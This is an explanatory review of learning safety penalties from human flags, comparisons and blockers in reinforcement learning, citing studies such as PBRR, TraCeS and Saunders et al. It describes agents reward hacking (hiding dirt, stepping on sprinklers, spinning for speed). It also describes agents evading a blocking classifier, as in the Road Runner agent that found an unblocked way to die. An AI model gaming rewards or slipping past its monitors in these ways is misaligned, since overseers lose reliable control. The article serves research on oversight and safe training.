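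With this rule and 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS stayed under the cost limit of 25 on all twelve tasks. When Low and colleagues chose the runs at random instead, it went over the limit on two tasks, Hopper and BallRun, where a ball has to stay between two boundaries. The average cost on Hopper was 31.1 with random choice and 18.0 with the rule, and on BallRun it was 30.8 with random choice and 24.3 with the rule. The rule also gave a higher reward on ten tasks, usually by a small amount, but random choice gave a lower cost on five. Random choice was therefore often good enough, and the rule mattered most on tasks where, according to Low and colleagues, early runs can contain large, concentrated violations.

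Nobody has compared novelty and spread within the same learning method, so it isn't clear which is better. A reasonable mix would include some random recordings to measure how common the behaviour is, with the rest chosen for novelty or uncertainty.

### How much to ask about each recording

Reviewers can also save time by giving fewer labels per run. Low and colleagues varied this on four tasks with 1,000-step runs, keeping the number of labelled runs at 1,000. The table shows the average true cost, again with a limit of 25:

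| Labels per run | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.3 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| 25 | 14.3 | 28.3 | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 28.0 |

Cutting the labels from 50 to 10 did no harm on Ant, where the reward rose. On Walker2d, it pushed the cost over the limit and reduced the reward by about a sixth. The HalfCheetah results don't follow a clear pattern and may mostly be noise. Low and colleagues suggest that good walking in Walker2d happens close to the safety limit, so small errors in assigning the cost matter more. An engineer usually won't know in advance how close the best behaviour is to the limit.

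### What theory can promise

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) studied an agent that can ask whether a given action is safe in a given state. Their algorithm looks for states where earlier answers don't settle whether an action is safe, and asks about those. Under its assumptions, the agent never acts unsafely during training and very probably ends up with a nearly optimal safe policy.

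Choosing carefully what to ask people about can save labels. Suppose a car becomes unsafe above some unknown speed, which could be any of 1,000 evenly spaced values. Asking each time about the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities, so ten answers are enough to find the exact value. Asking about random speeds would take well over a thousand answers on average. Meanwhile, the car drives only at speeds the answers have shown to be safe.

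This reasoning needs a safe speed to start from and answers that are always right, since a single wrong answer can rule out the true limit for good. The true rule must also be among the algorithm's candidate rules, which is hard to guarantee because flags are meant for concepts nobody has defined. If the safe speed also depends on rain, and the candidate rules include only speed, ten answers won't find the right rule. Chirra and colleagues add that nobody had adapted the algorithm to complex environments.

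Saunders and colleagues describe a similar requirement for letting a human overseer take breaks. The mechanism that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is close to the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

### Do comparisons take less work?

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used comparisons between pairs of runs, instead of flags, to correct an existing reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

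$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{original}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction starts at zero and applies to transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its runs with runs from a reference policy, which could be an older controller or a copy of human behaviour. The reference doesn't have to be good, but it has to provide a useful contrast.

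PBRR assumes that people are more likely to prefer a run the further its total reward is ahead:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

The cleaning robot from earlier scored 24.0 for hiding dirt and 23.9 for using the bin. Under the original reward, the formula puts the chance that a person prefers the bin at only 47.5%. If the correction lowers the total for hiding dirt by 3, the chance rises to about 95%. Raising the total for using the bin by 3 would fit the person's choice equally well, but it might also reward unimportant things the robot did on that run, such as the route it took.

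PBRR therefore adds two terms to the usual loss for comparisons. If the original reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the first term keeps the correction close to zero on both. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the second term keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred run, so most of the change has to be a reduction on the rejected one. The result is much like a penalty for flagged behaviour. But both terms weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so PBRR can still raise rewards that were too low, which a penalty from a flag classifier can't do.

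Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small gridworld in which an agent waters tomatoes. After two updates, PBRR did better than every alternative tested on three tasks and matched one alternative on traffic. The alternatives either learned a reward from scratch or corrected the original in other ways, and none of them used flags. A program made all the comparisons using the true reward.

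The amount of labelling was still large. Each round needed 361 comparisons each for the gridworld and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, so updating the pandemic reward twice took nearly 12,500 comparisons.

Flags might have taken less work than comparisons at the start. The 6,241 comparisons came from pairing 79 of the agent's runs with 79 reference runs. If a reviewer had flagged all of the agent's runs and accepted all the reference runs, those 158 judgements would have settled every comparison. Flags are less useful when both policies are acceptable or both are bad, because they don't show which run is better. Comparisons may therefore be worth the extra work later, once the obvious faults are gone, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this.

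### Choosing what to compare

In the tomato gridworld, stepping on a sprinkler square makes the tomatoes look watered, and this increases the original reward. One of the alternative methods showed people only runs from the current agent, picking the pairs it was least certain about. Every run headed for the sprinkler, so the runs differed mainly in how many tomatoes the agent passed on the way. The simulated person preferred runs with more tomatoes, the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent kept taking the same route. Showing the most uncertain pairs didn't help, because none of them included the behaviour people wanted.

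PBRR's reference policy watered a few tomatoes elsewhere, which gave people something better to compare with the sprinkler. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied that policy and ignored the remaining tomatoes.

PBRR can also stop improving too early. Suppose an agent can choose A, B, C or D, and B is the best. The original reward ranks A first, D second and B last, and the reference policy always chooses C. People prefer C to A, so the correction lowers A's reward and the agent switches to D. If people prefer D to C, the original reward already agrees with them, so the correction doesn't change and people are never shown B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, with unlimited, error-free comparisons and some further assumptions, the final agent does at least as well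 as the reference policy. This is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is poor.

They also describe an optional fallback that compares the two policies whose difference would be most informative. It has a guarantee on how quickly the agent improves if a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features. They left it out of the experiments because it is impractical for complex rewards.

### Comparisons still need a safety limit

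Comparisons are only relative, so they can't determine where a safety limit lies. Adding 100 to both totals in the formula above leaves the probability unchanged. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learned a cost and its limit together in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They needed a safe-or-unsafe label on every run as well as the comparisons, so their method adds to the work of flagging instead of replacing it.

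One method treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose estimated cost is 0. Safe runs should then score below 0 and unsafe ones above it. But a model can get every comparison and label right and still underestimate the average cost, because accidents tend to lead to more accidents, which gives a few runs extremely high costs. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another.

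Suppose nine runs out of ten are 3 below the limit and the tenth is 37 above it. The average is 1 above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. A model could score the nine safe runs correctly but put the tenth only 10 above the limit. It would still order and label all ten runs correctly, but its average would be 1.7 below the limit, so training would treat the policy as safe.

Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above the limit. With $\hat C$ as a run's estimated cost, they change the probability that it is unsafe to

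$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}}.$$

An unsafe run must now score $\delta$ higher to fit its label equally well. With $\delta = 20$, the tenth run would need +30 instead of +10, which raises the average to +0.3 and correctly classifies the policy as unsafe.

They proved that the dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the tenth run had been only 10 above the limit, the policy would have been safe on average, and the same $\delta$ would have made it look unsafe. Someone still has to choose a suitable width without knowing the true costs.

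Another part of their loss favours a wide spread of estimated costs, since an agent can't learn much if every run gets nearly the same score. To reduce the labelling during training, Li and colleagues first train the cost model on recordings that people have already compared and labelled, then update it with new labels while the agent trains. Reviewers can therefore do much of the work in advance, but not all of it, because the retrained agent may behave in ways the old recordings don't show.

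## What does the classifier learn when nobody has defined the concept?

More than one rule almost always fits a set of flags. Suppose a classifier uses ten yes-or-no features, and the recordings include 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Even if people label every recorded input correctly, a rule can give either answer on each of the other 24, so $2^{24}$ rules, or nearly 17 million, match all the flags.

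The classifier learns one of these rules, depending on what is common in the data and what kind of rule the model learns most easily. A decision tree, for example, starts with tests that sort many examples at once, so it tends to leave out a condition that matters for only a few. An engineer with a definition of the bad behaviour could use it to check inputs missing from the data. Without a definition, somebody has to notice that those inputs are missing and ask people to label them.

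### The snake that turns to save itself

Carmel and Katz found the needless turns in their Snake agent by looking through recorded state-action pairs. A rule for this fault needs three conditions: the snake was on course for the apple, it turned away, and nothing blocked its path.

The third condition is easy to miss because obstacles are rare in the data. When Carmel and Katz limited the tree to three levels, its main tests compared the snake's heading with the chosen action and with the apple's direction. On one path, the snake is heading down towards an apple below it and the agent picks another direction, and most of these pairs are undesirable. Obstacles had little effect and appeared only deeper in the tree. The three-level tree still had a balanced accuracy of 94.8%.

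A tree can score even higher than that and still ignore obstacles. If 180 of the 18,000 desirable pairs were turns that avoid a collision, a tree that got all of these wrong and everything else right would have a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. The full tree does use obstacles and had a balanced accuracy of 99.92%, but even that score is compatible with about 29 errors on desirable pairs.

Suppose the snake is heading down, the apple is straight below, and the snake's own body is in the next square. Carrying on means death, with a reward of −100. Turning moves the snake away from the apple, with a reward of −1. The shallow tree fires on the turn, and a modifier of 0.1 changes its reward to −10:

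| | Carry on | Turn | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −100 | −1 | 99 |
| Modifier of 0.1 | −100 | −10 | 90 |
| Modifier of 0.01 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

At 0.1, the false alarm takes nine points from the snake, but turning is still clearly better because the original penalty for death is so large. At 0.01, which Carmel and Katz used for Aurora but not for Snake, only the rewards from playing on would favour the turn. If the original penalty for death were only five points, crashing would beat turning even at 0.1, unless the snake could expect to gain more than five points by staying alive.

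The false alarm does more harm when the danger is further away. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can see the whole board, and carrying on leads to a death 25 steps later. That death counts for only $100 \times 0.9^{25} \approx 7.2$ points now. Ignoring other rewards, turning is worth it if it loses the agent 1 point, but not if it loses 10.

### Accidental features

In Snake, the tree leaves out an important condition. A model can also rely on a feature that has nothing to do with what people meant. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a known example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

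The most detailed experiments on this problem use comparisons instead of flags. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three robot tasks. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. Tien and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and on the true ones:

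| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the model rewarded speed. Removing the irrelevant features, including joint speed, improved the result drastically.

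That remedy didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was one that mattered to the task. In a simplified version, let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the patient's mouth. The right reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where $d$ is positive and $-|d|$ equals $-d$, so the comparisons couldn't distinguish the two rewards. But if the spoon is 5 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −5 and $-d$ is +5. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the mouth and even behind the head.

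The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs, so they couldn't reveal the mistake either. Tien and colleagues even found that a model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

In these experiments the learned reward was the agent's only reward, whereas a flag classifier usually adds a penalty to an existing one. Once an agent avoids the penalty completely, it has nothing more to gain from it, so the penalty gives it no reason to spin ever faster. Failures would probably be less extreme with flags. But a flag classifier can pick up an accidental feature in the same way, and measuring its accuracy on similar recordings would be just as unlikely to reveal the problem.

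*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reasons for their preferences can help. A robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger one was always red. The learned reward ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% when the colours were swapped, barely better than guessing. A model that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the small red cube.

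Their method uses a sentence such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers $\psi$, and a network being trained turns the robot's run into a list $\phi$. The method then splits the run into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Suppose $\phi = (2, 3)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$, where the first number stands for size and the second for colour. The part of $\phi$ along the reason is $(2, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 3)$. In the version that did best here, training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs, so colour can't explain the choice.

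This neat split isn't guaranteed, though. If large cubes are always red, the network could encode redness along the "larger" direction. Hwang and colleagues also trained the network on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, which probably helped it separate size from colour. After the colour swap, accuracy was 82% when the network was trained on both tasks with reasons, compared with 60% on both tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

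A program supplied all the choices and reasons, and every reason in the cube tasks was correct. Real reviewers may give vague or mistaken reasons, or none. But asking them to explain a quarter of their flags would be a fairly small request. Engineers can also break an accidental link directly by collecting recordings with a large blue cube.

### What a missing flag means

A classifier also needs examples of acceptable behaviour. Unflagged actions are the obvious source, but an action may have no flag because a reviewer approved it, overlooked it or never saw it.

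Suppose reviewers notice and flag only 40% of Aurora's needless slowdowns. If training treats the unflagged ones as acceptable, then in a state where slowing down is always wrong, the classifier learns that a slowdown has a 40% chance of being bad. With the usual 50% threshold, it never classifies a slowdown there as bad.

Engineers can correct for this if they know how much the reviewers miss. If reviewers never flag acceptable behaviour and notice a share $c$ of bad behaviour, then

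$$P(\text{flag} \mid s,a) = c \times P(\text{bad} \mid s,a).$$

Dividing the classifier's 40% by $c = 0.4$ gives the right answer, 100%. To estimate $c$, a second person can carefully check a random sample of recordings, including unflagged ones. Dividing by a single $c$ works only if reviewers miss the same share of faults everywhere. If nobody reviews recordings made at night, $c$ is zero for faults that happen only then, and no correction can recover them.

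People who are busy with something else may give especially few flags. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied people working alongside a robot. If they didn't give feedback at the time, the system could miss their poor impression of the robot's safety. People who started the feedback themselves gave fewer data points than people who were prompted, but their data were more informative and more sensitive to safety violations. This supports taking flags seriously, but silence is still hard to interpret because giving feedback meant turning away from the work.

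A separate "I can't tell" option would remove some of the ambiguity. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports a driving experiment in which a real user could label behaviour such as driving on grass or kerbs as unsafe, and could skip a query when the picture was unclear.

But skipping can also bias the data if people do it for a consistent reason. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who skipped every comparison in which both runs were bad. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on test comparisons as one trained on perfect answers, but the agent trained with it performed far worse. Engineers should therefore look at what people skip as well as what they label.

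### How the kind of feedback biases the penalty

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) compared several ways of teaching an agent about harm its designers overlooked. In one task, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. In another, a car splashes water when it drives fast through a puddle, which is worse if a pedestrian is nearby. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10.

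For each kind of feedback, the agent trained a model to predict the penalty in new situations and then planned again. Each kind has its own bias:

| Feedback | What happens | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | The person gives the penalty for randomly chosen state-action pairs | People may give the wrong numbers |
| Strict approval | The person rejects every action with a side effect | Mild and severe harm get the same penalty |
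| Lenient approval | The person rejects only severe side effects | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | The person stops the agent and chooses another action | Every other action in that state counts as bad, and anything the person doesn't stop counts as acceptable |
| Demonstrations | The person does the task, and the agent looks for differences from its own plan | Every difference counts as harm, and undemonstrated states provide no information |
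| Exploration | The agent tries actions in a simulator that gives penalties | Designers may set the wrong penalties, and the agent mostly explores near its usual route |

Strict approval is the type of feedback closest to flagging. It reduced side effects significantly with 500 queries, as did exact penalties. Corrections needed few samples because each one also gave the agent an acceptable action. But corrections can label acceptable actions as bad. If three of the five possible actions in a state are acceptable, a correction marks one as acceptable and the other four as bad, so two of the five labels are wrong. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but less reliable than the other types, and didn't always keep side effects low even when the agent saw more of them.

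The bias in strict approval matters most when some harm is unavoidable. For example, one route might cross three squares with mild side effects, for a true penalty of 15, while another crosses two squares with severe ones, for a true penalty of 20. Strict approval gives every rejected action the maximum penalty of 10, so the routes receive penalties of 30 and 20, and the agent takes the more harmful one. In the box-pushing experiments, strict approval did worse when side effects were unavoidable. Flags with two or three levels of severity would reduce this problem, but reviewers would have a harder question to answer.

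Saisubramanian and colleagues limited how much worse the agent could do at its task, and minimised side effects within that limit. Constrained reinforcement learning does the opposite, maximising reward while limiting bad behaviour. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the fastest one without side effects takes 23, the agent needs a slack of 3 steps to avoid them all. This approach suits side effects like dirty rugs, which people might tolerate if the clean route took ten times as long. Saisubramanian and colleagues didn't intend it for serious safety problems.

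### Facts missing from the recording

The classifier's inputs may not include the fact that made an action wrong. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's state, the robot could no longer distinguish rug from bare floor, and the learned penalties worked less well. The penalties also worked less well when they removed puddles and pedestrians from the state in the driving task.

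Suppose the car drives fast over 100 squares, ten of which have puddles, and a reviewer flags those ten. If the classifier's input doesn't include puddles, all 100 state-action pairs look identical. The classifier can only give each pair a 10% chance of being bad, so it classifies either all 100 as bad or none, depending on the threshold. More flags would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the classifier tell which squares have puddles.

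In Snake, a person watching the game also has more information than the agent. The person sees the whole board, while the agent's inputs cover obstacles only in the squares next to the snake's head. The person may approve a turn because it avoids a dead end five squares away, but the classifier can't distinguish that turn from a needless one.

Sometimes the classifier needs the missing information but the agent does not. In another experiment on the feeding robot, Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward model. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. It could learn to carry the spoon carefully on every run, as long as training penalised spills.

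This wouldn't work as well for the puddles. The right speed changes from square to square, so the car itself has to detect the puddles. If the classifier could detect them but the car couldn't, the car would get penalties it couldn't predict and might slow down everywhere.

When the agent can't get the information it needs, people may be able to change its surroundings instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. Removing the rug solves the problem without flags, even if every route to the goal crosses the rug.

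### Flags on the result instead of the cause

Even with all the facts recorded, a reviewer may flag the moment when the damage shows. Suppose Aurora speeds up for five intervals and fills a buffer, then starts losing packets in the sixth and slows down. A reviewer looking for trouble will notice the heavy loss and flag the sixth interval.

The flagged pair now combines heavy packet loss with slowing down, even though slowing down is Aurora's correct response to congestion. The five actions that caused the loss have no flags, so they count as acceptable. If the reviewer does this regularly, the classifier will learn to penalise the correct response, and more flags of the same kind would reinforce the error.

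Saisubramanian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying only side effects that appear immediately after the action. For delayed effects, reviewers could watch what happened before the damage and mark the earliest action they would have changed. That takes longer and requires some understanding of the system, because a person can recognise a traffic jam without knowing which green light caused it.

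### Whose standard?

People may also disagree about what is undesirable. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to label the same 50 scenarios by whether the main agent on a small apple farm behaved respectfully. Each of four agents owned an orchard, and the main agent earned its reward by picking apples. The participants' ideas of respectful behaviour differed widely.

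Simple percentages can hide this kind of disagreement when flags are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 100 of 1,000 recordings, and 40 of these are the same. They agree on 880 recordings, or 88%. But two people flagging 10% at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Blair and colleagues used a version of this measure for larger groups.

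A majority vote produces a single set of labels, which may not match any reviewer's view. Suppose Ana flags tailgating and late braking, Ben flags late braking and sudden lane changes, and Cara flags tailgating and sudden lane changes. Each behaviour gets two votes out of three, so the classifier learns to penalise all three behaviours, although each reviewer objected to only two.

Expertise doesn't necessarily solve this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts' ratings of chatbot replies about mental health. For one factor, professional boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, meaning that only roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

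One person's standard can also change. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a rating method designed for this. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, the method uses several categories for degrees of bad behaviour. It merges them as the agent improves, and can add new ones. It uses only the order of the categories, so it doesn't need a fixed score for each one. In a study with human raters on two robot tasks, it did better than an earlier rating method despite large differences between participants.

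Plain flags have only two categories, so they can't adapt like this. Suppose a reviewer flags roughly the worst tenth of each batch. In the first batch, that means cars that change lanes more than six times a minute. After retraining, it might mean more than twice. A car that changes lanes four times a minute is then labelled acceptable in the old data and bad in the new. Engineers could detect this change by having reviewers relabel the same set of recordings in each round, and then decide which standard to use.

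What people believe about the agent can also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants first watched a car drive safely, others watched it drive unsafely, and a third group watched neither. Among the 146 people in the final analysis, the videos significantly changed which driving they preferred. Similarly, a reviewer who has just watched ten crashes may flag a near miss that another reviewer would let pass. The effect may be smaller in ordinary flagging, because the experiment encouraged participants to think about what the car might do next.

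Blair and colleagues treat some of this change as useful, since people often work out what they want while thinking about examples. Their system asked each person for feedback, suggested features that might explain it, and asked whether other features mattered. A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new behaviour by that person's standard. Its judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue. But the participants labelled the test scenarios after their conversations, so the dialogue may have shaped their standards as well as recorded them.

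A separate classifier for each user makes sense for a personal assistant, but a traffic light has to serve everyone at the junction, so somebody still has to decide whose flags count.

### The same action somewhere else

The same person may accept an action in one place and reject it in another. Saisubramanian and colleagues account for this in their definition, where the penalty depends on the agent's action, the environment, and the user's tolerance.

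Suppose a hotel's staff flag their robot for pushing boxes across carpets. A warehouse later uses the classifier trained on those flags, but it has old mats that nobody minds getting dirty. If the robot's state records only that a surface is soft, the warehouse's robot will take long detours around the mats. Adding the type of building to the state won't help if all the flags come from hotels, because the classifier has no examples of what is acceptable in a warehouse. The warehouse staff would have to label some recordings of their own.

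### How far has anyone tested the central claim?

Carmel and Katz, Gajcin et al., and Chirra et al. all used written criteria or scripts to produce their flags. Their experiments therefore show only that a classifier can recover a rule someone has already written, and that retraining an agent with that classifier can reduce the flagged behaviour.

The scripts also avoided most of the difficulties described in this section, because they applied the same standard every time, missed nothing in their input, and produced no disagreements between reviewers.

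Simulated flags are useful, though, because researchers can measure exactly what the classifier got wrong only if they know the rule. This is how Chirra and colleagues could tell that their learned cost was too high when labels covered whole trajectories. If a method failed even with perfect labels, there would be little point in asking people to spend weeks flagging behaviour.

Simulations could also test more of the difficulties than these did. Tien and colleagues hid relevant facts and added several kinds of mistakes, and could still measure the damage exactly. Similarly, a script that simulates human flags could miss 60% of the bad actions, flag the result instead of the cause, or become stricter after each round. But researchers would have to choose the type and amount of error, and they would need to study people to find out which errors people really make.

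The Snake study comes a little closer to the intended use, because Carmel and Katz noticed the odd turns before they wrote a criterion for them. This is some evidence that people can find faults by watching, and that in this case they could describe the fault soon afterwards.

Tests with human labels are rare. The small TraCeS study used human labels, but the fault was a robot falling over, which is easy to define. Gajcin and colleagues left a user study for future work, and Chirra and colleagues called for experiments with real people because human feedback is often noisy.

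Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial in which people would classify undesirable behaviour and interpret the decision tree. They don't give a detailed design, but a useful version could start with a fault that several engineers recognise but have failed to define. One group would flag recordings independently, and researchers would measure how well their labels agree. After retraining, a second group would judge recordings from the old and new agents in random order. Neither the judges nor the people running the sessions would know which agent was which.

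If judges flagged 30 of 100 recordings from the old agent and 10 of 100 from the new one, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The trial should also include a third agent, retrained with the best rule that other engineers could write in the time the first group spent flagging. If that agent did just as well, the flags would have added little, even though they reduced the bad behaviour.

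## What happens when the agent keeps training against the classifier?

An agent can reduce its penalties by dropping the flagged behaviour or by switching to a version of it that the classifier misses. Either change raises its score, so training encourages both.

The cleaning robot scores slightly more for hiding dirt under the rug than for using the bin. Suppose the flag classifier takes 3 points off every run in which it detects hiding, but the flagged examples only show the robot pulling the rug from the left.

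| Behaviour | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the rug from the left | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| Use the bin | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Pull the rug from the right | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The highest-scoring policy is still to hide the dirt. The agent can learn this policy without knowing that the classifier exists, because it tries different actions and those that score well become more common.

The risk is smaller for Aurora because its original reward slightly favours the right behaviour, so even a slowdown that the classifier misses gets less reward than not slowing down. But that signal was too weak to eliminate the behaviour during the original training.

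### Why a good test score goes out of date

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of bad steps (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of acceptable ones (its specificity). If a share $b$ of the agent's steps are bad, the share of penalties that the agent deserves is

$$\frac{0.99\,b}{0.99\,b + 0.01\,(1-b)}.$$

For 10,000 steps, this gives:

| Bad steps | Penalties for bad steps | Penalties for acceptable steps | Share deserved |
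|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (15%) | 1,485 | 85 | 95% |
| 100 (1%) | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The top row is close to the mix in Carmel and Katz's traffic data. As retraining makes bad behaviour rarer, a growing share of the penalties falls on acceptable actions. By the bottom row, the penalties mostly discourage acceptable actions.

The table also assumes that the classifier stays 99% accurate, which it probably won't. In the top row, the classifier catches 1,485 bad steps and misses 15. If the retrained agent stops making the 1,485 that are penalised but still makes the other 15, the classifier catches none of the bad steps that remain. Its sensitivity falls from 99% to zero, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. A test score on old recordings therefore depends partly on how the old agent behaved.

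Random errors in the classifier do less harm than systematic ones, because an agent can't learn to rely on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on language models, reports that training often works despite random errors in the reward, but that agents can exploit a systematic error once they encounter what triggers it.

### Stopping the action before it happens

Saunders and colleagues tested penalties and blocking over long training runs. In their scheme, a person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent gets a penalty instead of its normal reward.

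Saunders and Sastry did this watching themselves, for about 4.5 hours per game. They then paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether a person would have stepped in. They set its threshold low, accepting some false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The blocker then took over from them, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

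| | Pong | Space Invaders | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Losing a life on Level 1 |
| What replaces a blocked action | Moving up | The same action without firing | Another action, which the agent chooses |
| Catastrophes without oversight | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Catastrophes with the final blocker | 0 | 0 | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

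In Space Invaders, the overseers had trouble collecting varied examples. Once they stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have had to watch for 70 hours to see enough of the missing cases. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

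The comparison agents began under human oversight but later received only the penalty, with nothing to stop the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any score the agents reached, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. The Space Invaders agent could only learn from rewards of +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they still caused some in all three games.

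### Forgetting the penalty

Saunders and colleagues traced the continuing mistakes in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier while learning something else. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its experience no longer includes the penalty. Training keeps adjusting the network to play better elsewhere, and these adjustments can also change what it does near the bottom. Eventually the agent goes back there, gets the penalty and learns to stay away again.

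To test this explanation, they counted how often a blocked agent that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They compared an agent that was still learning with one whose learning rate they had set to zero, which stops the network from changing. They also compared choosing actions at random, according to the network's probabilities, with always taking the most likely action. The table shows attempts per episode:

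| | Still learning | Learning rate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most likely action every time | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, so random exploration can't be the main cause. Stopping the learning reduced them in both cases. In the ordinary agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game.

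This matters less if engineers stop training before they use the agent, because the network then can't lose what it has learned. But they need to test the exact version they plan to use, because if they stop when the probability happens to be 0.3, the agent will keep making the mistake.

Forgetting is still an unsolved problem for agents that must keep learning. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under a speed limit while removing and restoring a leg every million steps. Agents trained with existing methods generally couldn't both stay within the safety limits and retain what they had learned earlier. Two methods that discourage changes to important parts of the network only partly solved the problem.

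### The agent that died for points

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Agents can learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the unfamiliar Level 2. The flags therefore mark as undesirable a behaviour that the reward encourages, and the agent gains by finding a way to die that the blocker misses.

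An early version of the blocker stopped the usual trick, and deaths were rare for most of the training run. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to get killed, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the level, which is presumably why the blocker failed there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

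Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. Training the blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Such a large improvement for so little work suggests checking existing labels before collecting more. But a rate of 0.0001 still means about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

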